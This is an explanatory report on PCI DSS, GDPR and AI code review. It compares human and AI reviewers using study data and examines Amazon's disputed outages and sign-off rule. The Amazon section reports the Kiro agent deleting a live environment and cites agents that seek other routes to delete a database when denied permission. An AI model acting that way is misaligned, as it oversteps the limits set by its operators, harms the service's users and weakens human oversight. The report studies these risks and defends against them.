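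Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to build the support-access feature, then reads the result carefully and approves it. The number of people the standard requires depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer may review the code and a manager approves the release, so two people are enough. If the developer is the author and the agent is a tool, a second developer has to review the code, which brings the total to three.

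Treating the agent as the author fits the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. The developer who wrote the request will probably check the code against it. If the developer forgot to ask for administrators' accounts to be excluded, the code will match the request and still be dangerous. A colleague who had no part in the request is more likely to ask which accounts support staff can open.

Publications by the PCI Security Standards Council and by assessors mostly favour treating the developer as the author, although none interprets this requirement directly. In its AI principles, the council says that AI systems can't take on responsibility and that one person should be answerable for what each system does. *AI and PCI DSS*, an article by a former assessor, similarly argues that developers who accept a flawed suggestion from GitHub Copilot remain responsible, though it acknowledges that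 a machine wrote the first draft.

The assessor atsec has the clearest rule on authorship. Its principal consultant, Yan Liu, explains in the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange* that staff may not use AI tools "for authorship". Whoever uses AI to produce work, including code and reports, is its author and must check it by hand before it goes through the same quality checks as any other work. The rule applies to atsec's own staff, not to the companies it assesses.

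A sensible test is whether the reviewer helped decide what the change should do. It gives these results:

| How the change came about | Who reviews it | Fits the wording? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes it by hand | A colleague | Yes | Yes |
| A developer prompts an agent | The same developer | Only if the agent is the author | No |
| A developer prompts an agent | A colleague | Yes | Yes |
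| A developer prompts an agent, and a colleague rewrites part of the result | The colleague | Doubtful | Only for the part they left alone |
| An agent picks up an error report and writes a fix without a prompt | A developer who had no part in it | Yes | Yes |

The last case has another problem. The reviewer is independent, but no human author can explain why the fix works as it does. If the reviewer is also the first person to think about the change, no other human has assessed it.

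The reviewer must also know secure coding, which would exclude many of the people who now write prompts. At Dashlane, for example, product managers and support agents can produce code too. Even if a company considered a support agent independent of the code, that person probably wouldn't be qualified to review it.

### Can a second AI model be the reviewer?

An AI model can't meet the conditions for a manual review, because the standard calls for "individuals". But a company could classify AI review as automated, and then those conditions wouldn't apply. One model could write the support-access feature and another could review it, and no person would have to read the code. Requirement 6.2.3 doesn't clearly rule this out, as long as the review checks the code against secure coding guidelines and looks for vulnerabilities.

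GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) promoted a similar idea early on, suggesting that an AI helper could bring "an objective set of eyes" to pull requests and linking this to separation of duties. GitHub was developing such a product at the time, so it stood to benefit from the idea. A model has some advantages over a colleague, since it has no deadline and no reluctance to annoy the author. But it may miss the same problems the author missed, especially if the same model wrote the code.

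In the invented figures for support access, a second person cuts the share of flaws missed from 25% to 10% and the expected loss from $20,000 to $8,000. That person therefore misses 40% of the flaws that get past the first checks. Now replace the person with an AI reviewer that is just as good in general, but suppose that half the flaws that get past the first checks are ones it can never see. It misses all of that half and 40% of the rest:

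*12.5% + (40% × 12.5%) = 17.5%*

The expected loss is then $14,000, so the AI reviewer saves only half as much. A model from a different AI developer might miss fewer of the same flaws, but a company would have to test that by giving both models code with known flaws and comparing which ones they miss.

The risk of deliberate sabotage is a stronger reason to have a person review code. P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for protecting the software supply chain, includes AI-generated code in the code that needs peer review. It treats manual review by another programmer as essential for finding vulnerabilities planted on purpose, with automated tools as a supplement. If a company follows the council's advice to treat an AI system as a possible malicious insider, a second copy of the same system is a poor choice of reviewer.

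The council's AI principles would still keep a person somewhere in the process. AI may create, test and deploy software as individual steps, but a company shouldn't automate the whole route from creation to deployment. AI also shouldn't give management-level approvals, though it may provide information to the person who does. The principles require somebody to take responsibility for a release, but that person could do so after reading only an AI system's summary.

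When AI systems apply patches to a network, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts that a person may approve each system separately or, if the risk allows, give one blanket approval. The council doesn't extend blanket approval to a company's own code. If a company did, its manager would be approving changes before they were written.

The PCI Security Standards Council has been firmer about its own assessors. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to analyse data and review documents, but requires the lead assessor to make the critical judgments. This guidance applies to audits of companies and doesn't settle who may review a company's code.

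By mid-2026 the council was still discussing how its requirements apply to agents. *Enhance Your Community Meeting Experience with Interactive Workshops* (Malone, 2026) announced sessions for September to November on whether PCI DSS applies differently to people and AI agents. Tevora expects version 5.0 of the standard to address AI but has almost no details. Until the council decides, a company that wants to use an AI reviewer without a human one would be wise to ask its assessor first, because two assessors could reasonably read the current text differently.

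### Whether the law requires a human reviewer

PCI DSS is mainly a contractual obligation, but the assessor Andrew Barratt notes in Coalfire's *PCI DSS Approaching 20* that countries are increasingly adopting it into law. A law that adopted the current version unchanged would allow either manual or automated review, so it wouldn't necessarily require a person to read the code.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data of every kind. Article 32 requires organisations to take technical and organisational measures that provide security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the available technology, the cost and the possible harm to people. Its examples include encryption and regular testing of whether the measures work. Article 25 requires organisations to design data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the personal data they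 need for each purpose. Neither article mentions code review.

Article 25 is still relevant to the shop's customer export, because the shop would have to consider whether everyone who receives the file needs the phone numbers. An AI reviewer could raise that question, but someone who knows what the staff do with the file could answer it better.

Regulators impose large fines under these articles, and having human programmers didn't excuse Meta from two of them. The Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over the stolen Facebook tokens, including €240 million for breaches of Article 25. It separately fined the company €91 million for storing unencrypted passwords, partly because this breached Article 32.

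The GDPR requires adequate security, while a human-only rule requires a particular process, so the shop could comply with one and break the other. Two qualified people might read the support-access code as the process requires, while the shop stores its customers' passwords unprotected. Or the shop might let AI write and review the feature, then test every page as a customer, a support agent and an administrator. If those tests and its other measures suited the risk, the shop could satisfy Article 32 without anyone reading the code.

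Human review can still help a company defend itself. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, that a breach alone doesn't prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. A record showing that a qualified person examined the permission checks would be useful evidence, as would test results, but a record of an approval given in ten seconds might hurt the company's defence.

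PCI DSS lets companies choose either kind of duty. They can follow the written requirements or take a "customized approach", designing their own controls and showing that these meet a stated objective. For requirement 6.2.3, the objective is that nobody can exploit the software through coding vulnerabilities, which is a demanding standard for any reviewer, human or AI. Before anything goes wrong, assessors can check a process much more easily than a result, which may be why an industry with so many companies to assess writes most of its requirements as processes.

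Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use, but this duty doesn't apply to ordinary coding tools. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking exams and performing safety functions in certain regulated products. Writing software isn't on the list, so a coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because its code will handle phone numbers or passwords. A tool that also scored programmers' performance might, since the list covers monitoring workers.

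An agent could also write the code for a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Article 17 of the Act would require the developer to have procedures for quality control and testing, and people would have to be able to oversee the rankings. The developer could still choose whether a person or an agent wrote and reviewed the code that protects the applicants' data.

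## Studies of what human reviewers catch

An assessor can tell from a company's records that a review took place, but not how many flaws the reviewer missed. Researchers measure this by planting known flaws in code and asking developers to review it, though few have tried this with code that handles logins.

### Reviewers find more when somebody mentions security

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a website. About 71% had at least three years of professional experience, and 65% reviewed code every day. The code had two planted flaws. When a database command failed, the program wrote the whole command to a log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also hashed passwords with MD5, a fast function that experts have long considered unsafe.

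One group received ordinary review instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security problems, and gave two of those groups a checklist as well.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
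| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Mentioning security to reviewers greatly increased their detection of vulnerabilities. The checklists produced no statistically significant further improvement, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code. The one person who found the logged password without a prompt worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about that kind of mistake. Others who weren't prompted said they had concentrated on structure and readability, and one assumed that somebody else would assess security separately.

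More than half of the prompted participants still missed the logged password. Real reviewers might do worse, because an instruction that works in a single session could lose its effect after they have reviewed a hundred changes. Most people who opened the experiment also didn't finish it, so the 150 who did may have been unusually motivated. Both flaws were visible in the code under review, whereas many missing permission checks, which Chromium OS reviewers often overlooked, are not.

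Developers who check an AI tool's code as they work also tend to overlook security. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes 14 coding sessions. In one, the AI wrote a profile-update function that took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending a different ID. The participant spotted this immediately. Another participant found an unrelated problem by asking the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

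Telling developers beforehand that their code will be assessed for security doesn't guarantee that it will be secure either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers who knew about the assessment completed security programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure.

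### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

Disclosure rules like Authelia's depend on reviewers being able to use the information. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 software practitioners four short Python files with parts labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across those parts in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

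In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code with random labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on the ratings or the number of comments. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so reviewers elsewhere might react differently. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one comment.

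Engineers rated identical code as less secure when the label named a junior author. The effect was small, but it matters for a human-only rule because a company would probably give its login code to senior developers, whose colleagues might then trust it too readily.

Some people distrust AI code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two fixes for a real vulnerability. AI models had written both fixes, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of them. Some participants switched to that fix, but most ignored the information. Such a preference could lead a reviewer to reject a good fix, and it doesn't show that the reviewer would find more flaws.

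### How projects handle pull requests from agents

To study how people review agents' work when they aren't being watched in an experiment, researchers use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, mostly in 2025. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among about 33,600 from popular projects. They compared these with the agents' other pull requests and with changes that people wrote for the same projects.

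| Pull requests | Share merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| People, security-related | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

The agents' security-related changes also received more review comments, an average of 2.5 against 1.0 for their other changes, which suggests extra care. However, size explains much of the difference in merge rates. Most of the security-related pull requests had long descriptions, which usually go with larger changes. Among pull requests with short or medium descriptions, projects merged security-related and other changes at about the same rate.

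A median of seven minutes leaves very little time to review anything except a small change. But OpenAI's Codex opened about two-thirds of the pull requests in the collection, and one project accounted for 8,913. The median therefore mostly reflects how people used Codex. Codex's security-related pull requests closed even faster, in a median of about four minutes, and projects merged 87% of them.

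*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined a different collection and found no human review for more than half of the agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, similar to the rate for human-written changes.

That improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. By comparison, 21.5% of human-written pull requests had no independent reviewer. The payment card standard's purpose suggests that a company should treat that developer as the author, and a company that did so would count those agent changes as having no independent review.

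The amount of review varies by product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's.

### Acceptance is a poor measure of quality

A high acceptance rate could mean that an agent writes good code or that its reviewers are careless. One way to check is to run a scanner on the code before and after each change. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues did this in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) for 675 pull requests from AIDev, which they selected using a narrower definition of security-related work. In 104 of them, the change introduced at least one new warning.

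| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new security warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Accepted changes were as likely as rejected ones to have a new warning. Among the Codex changes, 15 of the 121 accepted had warnings and none of the 16 rejected did. Maintainers often rejected changes for other reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. One of the best predictors of acceptance was how often the project had accepted the same requester's earlier work.

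The reviewers may still have been useful. Scanners raise false alarms and rarely detect missing permission checks, so the rejected changes may have had serious flaws that only the reviewers noticed. But a company can't use its acceptance rate to show that an agent is ready to work on login code.

### Habit and overload

Automation bias should grow as people get used to a tool that is usually right. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's review history, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

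Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), reports that the effect of experience remained after accounting for the date and the size of the change.

The agents also improved during 2025, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They see the drop in comments as a sign of falling effort, since people whose approvals rose most also tended to comment less, but better code also needs fewer comments. Their finding is compatible with the rise in human review that Agarwal and colleagues observed, since reviews may have become more common but less thorough.

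Overload is harder to separate from habit. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That could reflect a growing backlog, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. It also cites a study in which developers sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that an agent's code was correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among code reviewers as subjects for future experiments.

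Giving reviewers an AI tool can narrow what they look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI-written review as a starting point. With the AI review, they concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Today's models would point to better places, but a reviewer could still neglect the rest of the code. A company could avoid this by having the person review the change before seeing the AI's comments.

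For the main part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse 3,100 online articles and Reddit threads about code review. Many of the developers who wrote them believe that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim. They also commonly believe that AI code looks so polished that reviewers check it less carefully. Some complain that nobody can explain why the code works as it does. One developer proposes a rule, almost identical to the human-only rule, that security and authentication code "must be written by a human and reviewed by a lead engineer".

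The analysis records people's beliefs, so it can show that many worry about skimming, but not how often reviewers skim or how many flaws they miss as a result. Agarwal and colleagues warn that enthusiastic early adopters and companies with products to sell are overrepresented, and that AI may have written some of the texts.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same flaws?

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, September 2025) reported that Copilot's review feature often missed critical vulnerabilities, such as forms that let attackers run database commands, and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and spelling. By mid-2026, the best AI reviewers could find most of the bugs in a much harder test.

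*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people had discovered the other half only afterwards. The researchers did not tell the AI reviewers that the changes contained bugs. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments, taking an average of about ten minutes and $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a few months earlier, identified 47.7%.

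The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed, which set the human success rate at 50%. It therefore isn't fair to compare that rate with the AI's 72%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers had missed, but it missed 20.4% of those they had caught. People and AI therefore miss somewhat different bugs, and together they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in the test.

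These figures cover bugs of every kind, so they don't show whether people and AI miss the same authentication and authorization flaws. Their misses may overlap more when the flaw is a missing permission check. The AI reviewers did worse when a bug wasn't visible in the changed lines, and Chromium OS's human reviewers seem to have struggled with such bugs too. A person and a model can both review the shop's support-access code without being told that administrators' accounts need extra protection.

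The AI reviewers also did much worse on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines and more required knowledge of the project. A company's internal login system may be more like that code than like a popular open-source project. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, but they recommend keeping people involved. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that coding agents supersede human inspection. Stronger models have come out since Yang and colleagues ran their test, so current AI reviewers would probably score higher.

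### How much a review reduces the expected loss

The second factor in the expected-loss formula is the chance that all checks miss a flaw. The support-access example assumed that a second reviewer would miss 40% of the flaws that had got past the other checks. The results from Braz and colleagues suggest that this was optimistic:

| If the reviewer missed flaws as often as | Reviewer misses | All checks miss | Expected loss |
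|---|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | – | 25% | $20,000 |
| The original assumption | 40% | 10% | $8,000 |
| The logged password, without a security prompt | 97% | 24% | $19,400 |
| MD5, without a security prompt | 79% | 20% | $15,800 |
| The logged password, with a prompt | 54% | 14% | $10,800 |
| MD5, with a prompt | 39% | 10% | $7,800 |

An ordinary review might save as little as $600 of the $20,000. A reviewer who knows to look for security problems could save about half or more, but matches the original assumption only for MD5, which an informed reader can recognise from a single line. A permission flaw may be harder to find than either of these, and flaws that have already got past other checks may also be harder to find than average.

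Adding an AI reviewer could help more than asking the same person to try harder. If it caught 64% of the flaws the person missed, as Opus 5 did with bugs in general, the $10,800 in the table would fall to about $3,900. The saving would be smaller if the AI and the person were more likely to miss the same permission flaws than the same bugs in general.

### Would fewer reviews be more careful ones?

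A company could require human review only for a small tier of sensitive changes, so that people might read them properly. If that tier held one in seven changes and total reviewing time stayed the same, reviewers could spend seven times as long on each. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password. Reviewers would also know that any change in the tier was sensitive, which might have the same effect as the security prompt.

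But the company might use the spare time for other work. The same few experts would also review one login change after another, most of them fine, and might become habituated. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers to prevent this, but a team with only one or two people who understand its login system can't do that. Changes outside the tier would lose human review, including any that someone had wrongly left out of it.

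None of these studies tested whether a small tier makes reviewers more careful. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners who recommend saving human attention for important changes, but the paper presents its conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. A company with many teams could test the effect by introducing the tier in a random half of them, planting harmless flaws in sensitive changes and removing them before release. The trial would need to last months, because reviewers might be careful at first and then become less so as they get used to the tier.

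## Amazon's reported senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. The report followed a series of outages, and the Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

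### The Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending, went down in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connections that a program runs on. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

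In a rebuttal published in February, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The company said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live system.

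The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The interruption required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that carried it out, so removing either would have prevented it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system. Quinn (2026) is harsher in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accusing the company of blaming its engineers to protect an AI product.

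### The retail outages and the reported rule

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, summarising internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and says Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the problem. On 5 March, a six-hour outage stopped customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. According to the documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because of a production change made without the formal documentation and approval process.

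Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, told staff by email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". A weekly operations meeting on 10 March would examine the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also quotes the note as citing "novel GenAI usage" for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted before the meeting.

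The sign-off rule reportedly came from Treadwell's email. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both that report and Amazon's direct denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

In its second and fullest public rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause was that its systems let a user error spread too far, which it considers unrelated to AI. It denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

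### What remains unresolved

| Point | Press reports | Amazon's account | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The December interruption | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | A misconfigured role caused it | Why the role allowed the deletion |
| A second event involving AI tools | It was another service disruption | It happened outside AWS | What happened |
| AI's part in the retail outages | It was one factor in a trend since the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool | What caused the earlier incidents |
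| Senior sign-off | Treadwell told staff about it | There were no new approval requirements for AI users | Whether managers proposed it and then dropped it |

The press reports rely on Treadwell's email, the briefing note, other internal documents and unnamed employees. Amazon relies on its own investigations, which outsiders can't check, and its public statements don't quote internal documents. Amazon is in the best position to know which rules it enforced, but it also sells Kiro. The deleted reference is weak evidence either way, since whoever deleted it could have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a bad draft.

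Amazon's rebuttal and the briefing note conflict partly because they cover different periods and use different definitions. The rebuttal covers outages over about a week, while the note covered several months. "AI-assisted change" can include a change an engineer made on a chatbot's advice, which "AI-written code" excludes. Amazon's claim that AI wrote none of the faulty code could therefore be true along with the note's claim that AI-assisted changes had contributed to the trend.

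The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial. An email about a planned measure doesn't prove that the measure took effect. The documents that NDTV summarises describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on those systems had to get two people to review each change and record it in an approval tool, whether or not they used AI. That doesn't contradict Amazon's denial, which was about engineers working with AI tools.

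Later coverage made the rule look more certain than it was. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the additional senior reviews as fact. TechRadar's headline, *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, extends the rule to senior engineers, although the article describes them as the approvers.

Amazon's later statements fit poorly with such a rule but don't settle the matter. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* to put AI into their daily work and said it was best to judge them by long-term outcomes. That was seven months after the outages, so it is weak evidence of what managers wanted in March.

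### How the reported rule would sort changes

Another company could adopt the rule as reported, whatever happened at Amazon. The rule depends on whether the engineer used AI and how senior they are, not on what the code does. The published schemes that sort changes by data or task at least reflect what could go wrong.

The table shows which changes would need extra approval if the imaginary shop tried both measures, assuming its login and checkout systems count as critical under the 90-day reset.

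| Change | Junior engineer with AI | Junior engineer without AI | Senior engineer with AI | Anyone, under the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add phone numbers to the customer export | Yes | No | No | Probably not, since only staff use it |
| Make reset links last longer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Let support staff open customer accounts | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Recolour a button | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it is at checkout |

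The sign-off rule treats all four changes the same. A junior engineer would need extra approval to recolour a button using AI, but a senior engineer could use it to build support access without that approval. The reset handles the reset links better, but it was designed to keep a shop running, so it could miss a system that holds everyone's phone numbers but isn't important for taking orders.

It is reasonable to consider rank, because a senior engineer is more likely to know that a wiki page is out of date or that a confidently worded suggestion won't work on a particular system. But the rule exempts the senior engineers who would probably write the login code, and it relies on seniority bringing security knowledge, which the study of Java developers' experience gives some reason to doubt.

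The rule could also use up the senior engineers' time. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight others, and each makes ten changes a week. AI helps with 80% of the changes, and 10% of all changes are sensitive, spread evenly across the team. The senior engineers would have to approve the other eight engineers' 64 AI-assisted changes each week, which would include only about six of the team's ten sensitive changes. Requiring a second engineer to approve every sensitive change instead would take ten approvals a week.

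These numbers are invented, but heavy AI use is realistic at Amazon. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. A sign-off rule would slow down the junior engineers who used AI as the company wanted. Some might avoid the delay by not mentioning that they had used it.

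Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the fall in comments among people who regularly review agents' pull requests.

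Wharton recommends a narrower rule, under which senior staff review AI-assisted or AI-suggested changes that affect things like revenue, legal compliance or customers' experience. This would probably exclude the button, and it explicitly covers changes based on AI advice. It would still exempt a dangerous change that somebody wrote without AI.

### Why code review would miss both faults

Amazon hasn't said what the engineer did with the advice from the wiki. If the engineer ran a command or changed a setting on a live system, there may have been no pull request to review.

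Even with a pull request, a reviewer might have approved the change. Suppose the shop's wiki says the "support" group contains only the shop's employees. That was true when somebody wrote the page, but the group now includes contractors. An AI tool reads the page and advises a developer to let the group open customer accounts. The developer writes one correct line of code, and a senior engineer who remembers the old arrangement approves it. The mistake is in the group's membership list, which isn't part of the change.

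Checking the advice would work better than rereading the code. The developer could look up who is in the group today, and the AI tool could show which page it had relied on and when somebody last updated that page. Wharton similarly suggests making agents cite up-to-date sources. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance after the incident.

The damage in the Kiro incident came from an action. An agent can delete an environment without changing the code that runs there, so a team could review all its code perfectly and still lose the service. A human-only rule that covers just the code would have the same gap. An agent barred from editing the shop's permission checks might still be able to change who has access by changing who belongs to the support group.

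### Whose permissions an agent uses

When an engineer starts an agent from their own account, the agent can often do whatever the engineer can. Engineers may need broad access for emergencies and rarely use most of it, but an agent might use any of it if that seems to help with the task.

Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it, without having been tricked by hidden instructions. If they lack permission to delete it, they look for another way. Explaining that deletion would harm the live system gave "dramatically better results", but an agent can still ignore an explanation. The account doesn't include Kiro's deletion in December, but the behaviour is very similar, and such behaviour weakens the argument that an agent is just like any other tool.

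Agents at Amazon now have their own identities, so a log shows that an agent did something on an engineer's behalf and not that the engineer did it. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible. A separate identity also makes it possible to give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has. Amazon limits them in three layers, which the shop could copy for an agent that changes the lifetime of reset links:

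| Layer | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| A fixed ban on destructive actions | No agent may delete the customer database |
| A maximum set of permissions for each agent | This agent may never read customer records |
| Permissions for the current task | Today it may change one setting on the test site |

The third layer would let the agent prepare the change but not release it. The first layer would still protect the database if someone misconfigured the other two, as apparently happened with the role in December. Brandwine doesn't consider any of this foolproof.

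After the Kiro incident, Amazon introduced peer review for production access, which adds a person at this stage. The company's short description doesn't make clear whether a colleague approves each grant of access or each action. Reviewers who approve grants would get fewer requests and might stay attentive for longer, but they would have to judge in advance everything an agent could do with the access.

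Software can help with that judgment. In December 2026, Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, said that a system called AWS Greenlight uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026). Automated reasoning applies formal logic to work out what a set of rules allows, including combinations that nobody has tried. Such a check could reveal that a role permits an agent to delete a live environment, but people would still have to specify that the agent shouldn't be able to do so.

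### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to more users only if nothing goes wrong. Rollback means returning to the previous version. Both reduce the harm term in the expected-loss formula. By Amazon's account, its systems failed to limit the harm in the wiki incident because they let one team's error spread too far.

Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers and a new version breaks the checkout. If the shop releases it to 1% of them, about 1,000 people have trouble paying. Completed orders in that group drop within minutes, and a program can restore the old version without waiting for a person.

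Permission flaws are harder to contain because they set off no such alarm. The share of people who receive the new version can also be a poor guide to the harm. If the shop gives support access to two of its 200 support staff, only 1% of them have the feature, but those two may be able to open all 100,000 accounts. It would be safer to start by limiting which accounts the feature can open, perhaps to test accounts and those of a few volunteers, and to have somebody try to get into the others.

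The first section's example assumed that a gradual release would reduce the harm of a flaw in support access from $4 million to $1 million. That is plausible only if the shop limits the accounts included and checks for the flaw at each stage. If nobody checks, the flaw reaches everyone on schedule and still causes $4 million in harm.

Rollback has limits too, and they differ between the four changes:

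| Change | What rollback fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Add phone numbers to the customer export | Future files | Copies that staff have already downloaded |
| Make reset links last longer | The lifetime of new links | Possibly the longer-lasting links already in people's email |
| Let support staff open customer accounts | Further access | Anything that staff saw or changed |
| Recolour a button | The colour | Any orders lost in the meantime |

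The shop could cancel the old reset links if somebody remembered they existed, but it can't make staff forget a customer's private details. For personal data, a quick rollback is therefore a weaker safeguard than for a broken checkout, and checks before release matter more.

Rolling back the code wouldn't have undone Kiro's deletion either, because the environment that ran the code was gone. A team can rebuild servers and settings from a saved template, but it needs a separate backup to recover data. It can measure how long recovery takes by deleting a copy of the environment and restoring it.

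## Enforcing the rule in a GitHub repository

A company can put its rule about sensitive code in a policy document, or it can configure its code-hosting site to block changes that break the rule. In internal documents, Amazon reportedly attributed its largest retail outage to a production change that skipped formal approval, and technical controls can prevent that kind of bypass. GitHub has settings for the review and deployment parts of the rule, but it can't verify that a person wrote the code.

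### Naming the reviewers

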